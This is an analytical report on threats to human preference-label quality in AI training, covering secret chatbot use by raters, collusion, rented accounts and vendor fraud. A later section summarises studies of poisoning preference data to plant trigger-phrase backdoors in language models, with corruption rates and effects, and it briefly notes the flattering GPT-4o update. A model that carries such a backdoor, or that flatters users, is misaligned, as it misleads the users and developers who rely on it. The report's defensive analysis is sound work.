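AI agents can now complete a whole survey with no person involved, but this still seemed rare in early 2026. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of modern chatbots. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown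 that AI agents could pass survey checks, objected that outsiders cannot test the tool.

Velutharambath and colleagues ran their survey between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 155 researchers who took part, 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those had seen AI use in their data. This is the share of researchers who noticed the problem, which could be far from the share of answers affected. Among those with more than five years' experience it was 60%, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. Researchers who worry about the problem may also have been more willing to respond. (Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

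The newest evidence from commercial AI training comes from journalism. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects in September 2026, and two said that people had lost their work for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. The dismissals show that some people use AI even on well-funded projects that forbid it, but not how many do so undetected.

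### Written answers and choices

Most of these figures concern written text, though the self-reports cover AI use more generally and the study of AI agents covers whole surveys. None of them measures how often raters let a chatbot choose between two responses, which is what developers need to know about preference labels.

Xu and Malkin could not tell whether participants had used AI to answer the multiple-choice questions in their survey, but one result suggests that many had not. Of the participants suspected of using AI, 67.4% passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the rest, even though every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly. Some people may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions.

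AI use could be more or less common for preference labels than for text. Reviewers can't recognise it from the prose, because a choice contains none, although statistical tests can sometimes identify raters whose choices match a chatbot's too closely. But raters who want to save time can also click at random, which is even quicker than consulting a chatbot. The chatbot becomes the better shortcut when the developer checks raters against known answers. In the earlier example of a ten-minute comparison at $15 an hour, a rater who instead spends two minutes consulting a chatbot saves eight minutes, worth $2. If the chatbot is right as often as a careful person, that rater is no more likely to fail a check than an honest colleague, so threatening to dismiss people for wrong answers doesn't deter copying. Measures that stop random clicking could even lead more raters to copy from chatbots.

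Asking raters for a written justification, as NVIDIA did, gives reviewers something to examine. It helps less against a rater who lets a chatbot choose and then writes the justification without AI.

### Why copied labels do harm

The argument that secret AI use is harmful starts from the premise that developers who buy human preference labels want evidence that an AI model cannot supply. They presumably do, since human labels cost far more than a model's. The premise is secure when the contract forbids AI, as Mercor's does, but weaker when the task never mentions AI and needs only a correct answer.

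The next premise is that AI answers share errors. Suppose some of the five raters copy the same chatbot, which gives them all the same answer and is right 80% of the time, as often as a careful rater. The others work independently.

| Raters who copy the chatbot | Majority is right | All five agree |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 94.2% | 32.8% |
| Two | 89.6% | 41.1% |
| Three | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Five | 80.0% | 100% |

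A single copier doesn't make the majority less accurate here, because the chatbot replaces one equally accurate rater. With three copiers, the chatbot's answer is always the majority answer. The majority is then right 80% of the time, no more often than one rater alone, yet the five raters agree unanimously more often than five honest raters would. They are unanimously wrong on 0.8% of questions, 25 times the rate for five independent raters.

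Using different chatbots helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. To measure independence, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

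Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The judges count as k separate votes if φ is 0 and as a single vote if φ is 1. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. By the same formula, five raters who each consulted a different one of these models would provide about two effective votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

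People share errors too, but apparently fewer. Kohli roughly estimated that a panel of ten people provides 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

Models share mistakes on questions with definite answers, as well as on tasks like Kohli's, where the standard was the majority human view. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more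 strongly correlated errors.

A contractor who compares two ChatGPT responses may well ask ChatGPT which is better. The reward model would then learn ChatGPT's preferences, mislabeled as human ones, and the next version of ChatGPT would be trained to satisfy them.

AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to mark other models' answers as right or wrong. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges show a similar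 bias towards models trained on their output, and that this bias is especially hard to detect on subjective questions.

The danger is greatest when developers use human labels to test a model. If most of the raters copy the model under test, it will appear right even where it is wrong. Schroeder and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect when they scored language models against labels from people who had seen AI suggestions. The models' measured performance rose significantly.

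There is good experimental evidence that AI models share errors and favor their own outputs, but the experiments used AI judges openly. The damage to real preference data also depends on how many raters copy from chatbots and which chatbots they use, and there is no good public measurement of either.

### The objection that AI labels are more accurate

A developer might reply that the copied labels are better than the ones it would otherwise have received. This argument goes back to 2023. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) recounts a finding that ChatGPT beat both crowd workers and trained annotators at tasks such as identifying the topic of a text, at a thirtieth of the cost of Mechanical Turk. The studies of secret use also support this argument. On Prolific, summaries that the classifier marked as AI-written kept 40.1% of the important keywords, against 31.2% for the others. In the keystroke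 study, participants flagged for outsourcing their answers outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the argument is stronger now.

For questions with a correct answer, much of it has to be conceded. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time and three of the five raters copy it, the majority is also right 95% of the time, slightly more often than five honest raters. What the developer loses is the chance to combine the two sources. Suppose it consulted the chatbot openly, kept five honest raters, and overruled the chatbot only when at least four of them disagreed with it. If people and chatbot err independently, the result would be right 98% of the time:

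(0.95 × 0.993) + (0.05 × 0.737) = 0.980

A correct chatbot answer has a 0.993 chance of being kept, and the raters have a 0.737 chance of overruling a wrong one. Secret copying therefore leaves two and a half times as many errors as open use of the chatbot would, and the developer still pays human rates for the labels.

The objection is much weaker when the labels are meant to record what people think. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) summarises research in which AI labels matched or beat those of crowd workers on some tasks but got worse on subjective ones, such as recognising hate speech and sarcasm. Kohli's results fit this pattern. On a preference benchmark with set answers, the best single model was right 95.5% of the time. On the three datasets where the majority answer of 100 people was the standard, the best model agreed with the majority on 71.8% to 91.2% of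 items. The tasks differ in other ways, and newer models may do better.

Raters who copy a chatbot's choices would distort preference data even if the chatbot always picked the response most people prefer, because minority preferences would be underrepresented. Suppose 60% of people prefer Response A to Response B. The formula that turns choices into scores gives A a best-fitting lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Now suppose three raters in five copy a chatbot that always picks A, while the rest choose for themselves. A then wins 84% of the recorded comparisons, and its lead rises to 1.66, about four times what it should be. The reward model therefore treats a mild preference as a strong one.

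If raters have a say because they represent the public, an AI's answer cannot replace theirs even when it correctly predicts what they would have said, just as correctly predicting someone's vote does not give anyone the right to cast it for them.

Many preference tasks require raters both to check facts and to make subjective judgments. Choosing the better of two answers about a drug's side effects, for example, involves checking medical claims and deciding which explanation a worried patient would find clearer. A developer could separate these by openly using an AI system to check the claims and asking raters only about the explanation. Raters would then have fewer tedious tasks to hand off to AI, and the developer would know which part of the verdict came from a person.

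## Collusion, traded accounts and one person behind many raters

A developer gets fewer independent opinions than it paid for when raters coordinate their answers or when one person rates from several accounts. The same happens when raters paste the same question into the same chatbot, because they give the same answer even without coordinating.

### When dependence counts as collusion

Collusion is dependence between raters' labels that does not come from the item itself. Honest raters often agree because they have read the same response, and they may all stumble over a hard one. Both effects come from the item. To isolate collusion, hold the item fixed and ask whether one rater's label helps to predict another's. If raters A and B are independent, it doesn't, and their chances multiply:

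P(A and B both say "yes", given the item) = P(A says "yes", given the item) × P(B says "yes", given the item)

If raters A and B judge a response independently and each has an 80% chance of being right, both are right 64% of the time. If B copies A, both are right 80% of the time and both are wrong the other 20%.

Some dependence between raters' labels doesn't compromise their integrity. Suppose someone explains on a worker forum that, under the guidelines, a rounded figure does not count as a factual error. Raters who see the post will agree more often because of it, but each of them still has to read the response and apply the rule, and if one misreads a date, the others don't repeat the mistake. Similarly, two raters whose instructor taught them a wrong rule will make the same mistakes. This weakens a majority vote, but their labels still have integrity, and the remedy is better training.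 The definition therefore has to treat the standard a rater has learned as part of how that rater reads the item. A post that gives the answer to a particular item is different, because people can submit that answer without reading anything.

This definition does not depend on motive. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of research, describes colluding workers as those who share information to gain an advantage. Taken literally, that includes forum members who swap tips on the guidelines to get more work accepted, but excludes the strangers who use the same chatbot. Two friends who read every item, talk it over and both submit the answer they agree on are a harder case. They may well be more accurate together than either would be alone, but they still collude in the sense used here because the developer records one opinion as two.

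### Five accounts and fewer than five opinions

The crudest way to collude is to agree on a rule that ignores the item. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016), a theoretical paper on paying raters, gives the example of workers who report one answer for every odd-numbered task and the other for every even-numbered one. If three of the five raters do this, their answer always wins the majority, whatever the two careful raters say, and on a yes/no question it is right half the time. Three raters who each clicked at random would do less harm, because their guesses would often cancel out and the majority would be right 72.5% of the time.

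The usual measures of agreement would not reveal the three colluders. All five raters would agree on 34% of questions and the average pair would agree on 67%, compared with 33% and 68% for five honest raters. A developer would have to look at individual pairs to notice that three accounts always agree with one another and agree with the other two only half the time.

Collusion also makes honest raters look unreliable. In an honest panel of five, a rater who is right 80% of the time sides with the majority on 81% of questions. Alongside three colluders, that falls to 50%, no better than chance. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with the majority would then drop the two honest raters. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes the same danger when one person floods a task with answers from many accounts, causing responsible workers' answers to be rejected.

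*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tested majority voting by adding artificial colluders to real datasets. On each task, the colluders all gave the same randomly drawn label, and the researchers added more colluders until half of all labels were harmful. A vote weighted to correct for uneven participation stayed more accurate than a simple majority, and its advantage was larger against colluders than against ordinary spammers. But these colluders answered every task, which probably made them easier to discount. A group that spread its answers over many accounts might not stand out.

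A shared answer list does less damage than a blind rule, because somebody has read the item. The majority is then right only as often as the list's source, as when three raters copy one chatbot. A shared list of the developer's hidden test items is more dangerous, since it lets raters pass the checks and spam everything else. If one careful person works three accounts, which researchers call Sybils, reads each item once and enters the answer three times, the majority is right only as often as that person. If that person uses the accounts on separate items instead, each panel gets only one of their votes, but the reward model learns more from one person's taste than the developer intended.

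Conversely, several people may share one account, as when relatives take turns on it. Their labels need not depend on one another, so this is not collusion, but it makes the account's record misleading. On questions with two options, if a rater who is right 90% of the time splits the work equally with one who clicks at random, the account will be right about 70% of the time, which is neither rater's accuracy. A skilled member can also pass the entrance test and leave the paid work to someone else.

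These practices violate different conditions of label integrity. The last column assumes that everyone who reads the items is right 80% of the time.

| Practice | What fails | Majority of five accounts is right |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters agree on answers without reading | The raters did not do the task | 50% |
| Three raters submit answers from one list | They did not do the task, and the judgement is someone else's | 80% |
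| One careful person works three accounts | At least two accounts credit the wrong person | 80% |
| A careful team shares one account | The account credits the wrong person whenever its owner is not working | 94.2% |

Researchers disagree about how far a developer can detect collusion from the labels alone. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) says that it is impossible without knowing the true answers. That seems right if everyone on a panel colludes, since there is nobody to compare them with. Smaller groups do leave a pattern, and the 2018 survey describes methods that search for unusually strong dependencies between raters. But three excellent raters would also agree nearly all the time, as would three people with the same bad training, so the pattern is a reason to investigate raters rather than ban them.

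### The market in rater accounts

People who want an extra or better-paid account can try to buy or rent one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, followed traders through Facebook and WhatsApp groups that offered accounts on Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and similar platforms. Differences in pay drive the trade, because companies such as Outlier hire worldwide and pay what is customary in each country. A worker in India or the Philippines can therefore earn far more through a European or American account than through a local one. Some workers buy the account, while others work on it for the owner, who collects the pay and passes on a share.

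The reporters first posed as a man living in Spain. A trader with a Kenyan phone number wanted to use the man's Spanish identity documents and phone number to open an Outlier account. The trader claimed to get ten false accounts ready for work each day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID. A second trader offered to sell them, for $70, an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. They paid, and the trader demanded another $30, which they also paid, and then another $50. They never received the account.

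Next they posed as a Romanian account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. On an account that paid $35 an hour, the worker would get $14 and the owner $21. Six people from Kenya got in touch. One, who claimed skills in maths and chemistry, said that the owner of a Canadian account paid 50%. Another offered a team of workers but had no accounts for them, and complained that Outlier had "blocked my 40 accounts". Someone in India offered an Indian account for $25, although few people want one because wages there are low. AlgorithmWatch suggests that Kenyans were so prominent because Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, employed many people in Kenya until it left in March 2024.

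Most of this evidence is what strangers told a possible customer. The one attempted purchase was a scam, so the prices are only asking prices. The evidence for hired work is somewhat better, because two of the Kenyans showed images of Canadian and Italian accounts they said they had used. The number of labels that come from such accounts is unknown.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification, that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud, and that it promptly investigates flagged accounts. The complaint about 40 blocked accounts, if true, supports the company's claim that it catches fraud, but also means that one person had obtained 40 accounts. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said the company had started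 banning many more people.

Later reporting suggests that the market is large. Briefly's *AI training is booming* summarises a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real or fake AI training accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook, then removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. Internal documents also showed that Scale AI had struggled with fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years. The trade resembles an older one in delivery and ride-hailing accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had found such accounts for sale on Facebook for as little as $65.

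Cheap accounts weaken the threat of dismissal. In the earlier example of random checks, a rater had to have $90 at stake, and a replacement account at $70 would cost less than that. Hired workers may still have reason to be careful. The one with the Canadian account blamed suspensions on poor work and described good work as the way to keep an account.

### What a good label from a rented account is worth

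A Kenyan mathematician using an Italian rater's account may judge a proof as well as anyone in Italy. The label lacks integrity because it is attributed to the wrong person. But if the question has a definite answer, the label may be as useful as one from the rater the developer asked for, and discarding it could make the dataset worse.

When an account is rented, the developer can no longer rely on what it has on file about the rater. The mathematician may be highly qualified, but the qualifications on file belong to the account's owner, and the next person to rent the account may have none. A rater's nationality matters little for judging a proof but a great deal for judging whether a joke works in Italian. It matters most when raters are meant to represent a public, since a Kenyan's sincere opinion does not tell the developer what Italians think. NVIDIA's figure of 6,400 raters in 77 countries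 and regions is therefore only as reliable as the identity checks behind it.

Rented accounts also mean that five accounts may not be five people. If one skilled renter controls three of the five, the majority's accuracy falls from 94.2% to 80%. Every label is still a careful judgement, so checking labels individually would not reveal the problem.

AlgorithmWatch compares the trade in accounts to colonialism, because Europeans can profit from their residency while workers in poorer countries do the work for a fraction of the pay. Equal pay for equal work would remove the main reason to rent a foreign account, but it would not stop a banned spammer from buying a new one, or one person from running several. Excluding whole countries, as Scale AI has done on some projects, probably increases demand for traded accounts, since it leaves honest workers there with no legitimate way to join.

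### When the vendor organises the fraud

A vendor's own managers can also organise the deception, as prosecutors allege happened in market research. In *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for New Hampshire announced charges against eight people connected with two survey companies, Op4G and Slice. According to the indictment, senior leaders at Op4G decided in 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating survey data. They and their associates allegedly recruited people they called "ants" to pose as genuine respondents and fill in surveys for a small fee. Some of the organisers also took large numbers of surveys themselves, according to the indictment.

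The conspirators also told the ants how to answer screening questions and how long to spend on a survey, so clients who checked for suspiciously fast answers might have found nothing unusual. *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (2026), from the same office, reports that the companies billed more than $10 million for tainted work between 2014 and early 2025, and that false data generated about 90% of their revenue in later years. The radio station WZID reports that investigators counted at least 64 alleged victims, including Google and several universities.

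This case did not involve AI training and is not evidence that any AI vendor has done the same. But AI developers also buy judgements from vendors that recruit the raters and verify their identities. Vendors paid by volume have an incentive to overlook duplicate accounts, and a developer that relies entirely on its vendor's checks could not tell whether the vendor was overlooking them.

### Identity checks and the data they create

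A document check at sign-up doesn't establish who uses the account a month later, so a platform that wants to prevent renting has to check again. At Outlier, a firm called Persona checks the documents and face videos. Bot Mutiny reports that the privacy group noyb, in its complaints against Scale AI, objects that these checks are invasive and that Outlier repeats them without explanation. A research collective called DiPLab found that Outlier's tracking data could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session. Such a record might help show that two accounts belong to one person, but it exposes every honest worker to the same scrutiny.

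Stored evidence can also leak. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, faced at least seven class actions after a breach exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). *Mercor Data Breach*, by the law firm Hausfeld, summarises one of these complaints, which alleges that the attackers took about four terabytes of data. Hausfeld says the data may include recorded interviews and identity-verification materials.

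Material of that kind could help someone open accounts in another person's name. Criminals already use stolen identities to get remote jobs. In April, The Washington Times (2026) reported prison sentences of 108 and 92 months for two Americans who had used stolen identities to help North Korean IT workers infiltrate more than 100 companies. A vendor could reduce the risk by keeping the result of each identity check and deleting the documents and video, but it would then have less evidence to show a developer who later asked who had really done the work.

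## Raters who mean to change or damage the model

An adversarial rater chooses whichever labels will help change or damage the resulting model. Such a rater can pass every identity check, read both responses carefully and then record the wrong one on purpose. Careful raters may also hope to influence the model, but they do it by giving the judgement the task asks for.

One test of a rater's motive is whether they would give the same label if they knew the developer would delete it before training. A spammer would, because they care only about the payment. A rater who sincerely disagrees with the guidelines also would, because they are reporting what they think. An adversarial rater would have no reason to. Developers can rarely find out what a rater would do, but the three cases need different remedies.

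### Dissent, protest and bloc votes

Suppose the guidelines tell raters to prefer responses that refuse to discuss doses of recreational drugs, and one rater, a nurse, believes that such refusals get people killed. If the nurse declines the task, there is no label to corrupt. If the nurse prefers the informative answer and writes in the comment box that the guideline is wrong, this is conscientious dissent. The label breaks the instructions, but the developer can see why and allow for it. If the nurse marks informative answers as better and invents other reasons, hoping that the model will start giving out doses, the nurse is an adversarial rater, even if the nurse is right about drugs and the model becomes safer.

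Protests over pay divide in a similar way. AlgorithmWatch describes an AI trainer, John, who earned $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage at the time. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which lowered his effective pay to about $11 an hour. A worker in that position might go on strike, which produces no labels, or click at random because the pay doesn't seem to justify more effort, which produces spam. A worker who picks the worse response to punish the company for the low pay is an adversarial rater, because that worker intends to damage the model.

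Users who vote as a bloc are harder to classify. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the CNN app's rating in Google's and Apple's app stores. People who did the same to a chatbot's answers, whatever they contained, would be both adversarial and colluding. But suppose a campaign group asks its members to read a chatbot's answers about abortion and press thumbs-down on any they find unfair. Members who do so sincerely are giving honest labels, but they are a problem for the developer because they do not represent its users.

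### What an adversarial rater controls

The American standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on AI systems partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For raters, the most important factors are the share of labels they control, what they know about the training process, whether they can choose which items to label, and their position.

An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from "white-box", which means knowing everything about it, to "black-box", which means knowing almost nothing. Most raters are close to black-box. They don't know which labels will survive filtering or how the developer will combine them, and sometimes they don't even know which model they are training. NIST explains that researchers study white-box attackers mainly to test defences against the worst case, so a successful attack in such a study is weak evidence that a real rater would succeed.

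Position largely determines the rest.

| Position | What the person can corrupt | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Their own labels, usually on items someone else assigns | Other raters on the same item, reviewers |
| Reviewer | The labels of everyone whose work they check | A second reviewer, if there is one |
| Vendor | Any label it delivers, and the choice of raters | The developer's own checks |
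| User | Their own votes, on prompts they write themselves | The number of other users, filtering |
| Someone who can edit stored labels | Any label, after raters and reviewers have finished | Access controls, a copy of the original records |

A contractor who wants to influence answers about one company may have to wait weeks for a relevant item. A user can raise the subject at once, and someone with access to the database can search for relevant items.

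### A contractor who chose the worst response

A contractor who has worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst response to sabotage the training. At other times the contractor paid no attention and chose at random, so one person produced both adversarial labels and spam. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". The account comes from one anonymous person and does not show whether any model changed as a result.

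The contractor's doubt seems justified. Suppose 300 people share a project equally, five raters answer each yes/no question, and one of the 300 always gives the wrong answer. A panel that includes this saboteur reaches the right answer only if at least three of its four careful raters are right, which lowers its accuracy from 94.2% to 81.9%. But the saboteur sits on only one panel in sixty, so accuracy across the project falls from 94.2% to 94.0%. Cox reports that some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors, and the effect would be too small to notice in a project of that size. Filtering labels as NVIDIA did, by keeping the three that agreed most closely, would reduce the effect further because it would often discard a lone saboteur's label.

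A single rater can affect the model more when each item gets only one label or when few people are qualified to label it. If a project has only four raters who read Icelandic, one of them may supply a quarter of the labels in that language. A rater who wants a specific change needs fewer bad labels than one who wants to make the model worse at everything.

### Poisoned preferences in the laboratory

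Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested its effect on 22 open models, which ranged in size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers corrupted a small part of a public preference dataset, trained each model on it, and compared the result with the same model trained on clean data.

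Four of the eight scenarios aimed to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, as an advertiser or propagandist might want. The other four aimed to make it less helpful, less truthful, less honest or worse at following instructions. In each case the model was supposed to misbehave only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

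With 3% of the data corrupted, the phrase raised the frequency of the planted subjects by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and 81.9 points in the most vulnerable. Without the phrase, most models stayed within 2% of their clean versions, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the change.

In the other four scenarios, the team corrupted 5% of the data and scored the answers with a separate reward model. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, on a scale where two of the models normally scored about 63. Honesty fell by at most 12 points.

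Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rise in planted mentions was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the one with 14 billion parameters and 54 for the one with 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was slightly more resistant. All 22 models are from 2024 or earlier and are much smaller than today's leading systems, so neither trend is strong evidence about those systems.

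Fu and colleagues also varied the corrupted share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose roughly in a straight line. For the model Llama-3-8b and the word "Tesla", the fitted line is

ln(frequency) = 143.37 × share − 7.41

Their formula suggests that very small amounts of poison have little effect, although they conclude that even a minimal amount can substantially alter a model. Each additional percentage point of corrupted data multiplies the frequency by about 4.2, but the starting point is only 0.06%. Corrupting 0.1% of the data would raise it to 0.07%, and corrupting 3% would raise it to about 4.5%. The effect also depends on the phrase. With other phrases, the same 3% raised this model's mentions of Tesla by 5 to 97 points.

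Two other studies put the attacker in a position closer to a real rater's. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that corrupting 0.5% of the feedback could cut a reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response from 75% to 44% when the backdoor was active. The backdoor reached the finished model only when around 5% of the feedback was corrupted. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on small open models that feedback from a single ordinary user could change the answers a model gave to everyone.

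### Why chosen errors do more than random ones

If two of the five raters on the panel click at random, each is still right half the time, and the majority is right 82.4% of the time. If those two are always wrong instead, the majority is right only 51.2% of the time, because all three careful raters then have to be right (0.8³ = 0.512).

However, a saboteur can be wrong every time only by always knowing the right answer, so the most skilled raters can do the most damage. If the two saboteurs are only as accurate as their colleagues and reverse their own judgments, they will be wrong 80% of the time, and the majority will be right 65.4% of the time.

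The harm also depends on how bad raters are distributed across panels. Suppose two panels answer 100 questions each, and two raters are always wrong. These raters cause about 25 extra wrong verdicts in total if each panel has one of them, and 43 if both sit on the same panel.

Concentrating errors on one subject has an even stronger effect on a reward model. Imagine a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 pit an accurate answer about some medicine against an inaccurate one, and suppose raters preferred the accurate answer in 800 of them. Its best-fitting lead is then 1.39. Reversing 500 labels at random across the dataset would affect about five of the comparisons about the medicine and lower the lead to 1.37. If all 500 reversals fell on the 800 correct labels about the medicine, the accurate answer would win only 300 comparisons in 1,000. Its lead would be −0.85, and the reward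 model would favour the inaccurate answer. The corruption rate, as a share of all labels, is 0.5% in both cases. (A real reward model would also apply what it had learned from other medical comparisons, which might soften the effect or spread it.)

A rater's overall accuracy would barely reveal deliberate errors on a small share of items. Someone who deliberately mislabels 5% of items and is right on 80% of the rest is right on 76% overall, and so looks like a slightly weaker rater.

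*SAFER* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which researchers manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of preference labels, chosen for their effect. In a dataset the size of NVIDIA's, that would be about 120 items. But whoever chooses the labels needs to see much of the dataset, and a contractor does not.

Choosing the most harmful conversations to corrupt seems to matter less. When Rando and Tramèr compared this with corrupting random conversations, the results for the reward model were similar. But the random ones also all pushed the model towards the same behaviour. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this consistency makes poisoning efficient, because honest feedback on unrelated subjects does little to cancel it.

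### Attempts on deployed systems

There is no publicly documented case of raters successfully poisoning a deployed language model. The contractor's testimony is evidence of an attempt. The flattering GPT-4o update showed that user feedback can help make a deployed model behave worse, but OpenAI did not blame malicious users for it.

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where users helped train the spam filter by marking messages as spam or not spam. Spammers had taken over other people's accounts and used them to vote "not spam" on their own messages, which let them keep sending for longer. The team's detection method identified 1.1 million accounts that the spammers may have controlled. Bursztein counts at least four similar large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018,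 but does not report that any succeeded.

These cases show that people will corrupt labels on a huge scale when they can profit from it. A spammer earns money from each message that gets through and can quickly see whether the votes are working. A contractor who rates chatbot responses usually has neither advantage. A company that wanted chatbots to recommend its products would have a financial motive and could check the results by asking the chatbot.

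People who want to mislead AI systems also have easier methods than becoming raters. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning, and reports that coordinated groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The groups posted false text on the web where AI systems would find it, which required no access to preference data.

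### Whether laboratory attackers control too much

A developer could object that these experiments give the attacker powers that no real rater has. The objection applies strongly to *PoisonBench*, in which the attacker edited prompts and, in half of the scenarios, rewrote the preferred responses. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a rater who can change only the label. Such a rater must label the comparisons they are given, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that preference labels affect the finished model indirectly and in ways that are hard to predict.

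Rando and Tramèr make some of the same concessions. They assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the same prompts throughout training. They also call the corruption rate they needed probably impractical. In their dataset, 5% was about 2,100 comparisons. Producing them at ten minutes each would take one person around 350 hours. If 300 raters each did an equal share of the work, 15 would have to pursue the same goal.

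Their attacker's ability to write prompts was realistic, though. In the Anthropic dataset they used, the same person wrote the prompt and chose between the responses, and no second person rated them. Chatbot users also write their own prompts, so the result from Hillel and colleagues, whose attacker could only send prompts and vote on the answers, is harder to dismiss.

Even so, the main experiments let that one user supply 200 of 2,000 training examples. The model's agreement with a false claim about an invented animal then rose from 5% to as much as 65% on multiple-choice questions. In open-ended answers, which are closer to normal use, false claims took hold only at much higher volumes, appearing in 16% of answers when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers when the attacker supplied only 10%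 of the examples. The team could not test the safeguards that commercial developers use.

How well a popular chatbot is protected from a single malicious user depends on whether the share of corrupted labels matters or their number. If it is the share, the chatbot is well protected, because one user casts only a few of millions of votes. Hillel and colleagues think it is mainly the number. In a multiple-choice test on false financial news, a model trained on 100 corrupted examples and 10,000 clean ones chose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no corrupted examples. But one in a hundred is a far larger share than a single user would normally have. Rando and Tramèr concluded from a small comparison that the share matters more. How well training tolerates flipped labels is partly a mathematical question, and some training methods tolerate them better than others.

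The objection seems right for a lone contractor whose labels other people check, and in that case the laboratory figures probably exaggerate the danger. The objection is much weaker for a vendor or someone who can edit stored labels, since either could corrupt 5% of a dataset and choose which 5%. The risk from users depends on how the developer handles their votes. Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of people from supplying a large part of the training data, for example by limiting how many examples each user contributes. Such a limit works only if the developer can tell when many accounts belong to one person.

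## Gold questions and attention checks

A developer can test an account's labels, no matter who is behind it, with gold questions, which are hidden items with known answers. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes gold questions as the most common quality check in crowdsourcing.

### Gold questions, entry tests and attention checks

An expert usually answers a small set of items, called gold questions, in advance. Software then mixes these items into the work and compares each rater's answers with the expert's. According to *Quality Management*, a guide from the training-data vendor Appen, each wrong answer lowers the rater's accuracy score. If the score falls below a minimum, Appen removes the rater from the job and replaces all their labels with someone else's. On Figure Eight, the platform that Checco and colleagues studied,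 raters by default took a quiz of ten gold questions and then saw pages that each contained nine ordinary items and one gold question. They had to keep their accuracy on gold questions at 70% or higher.

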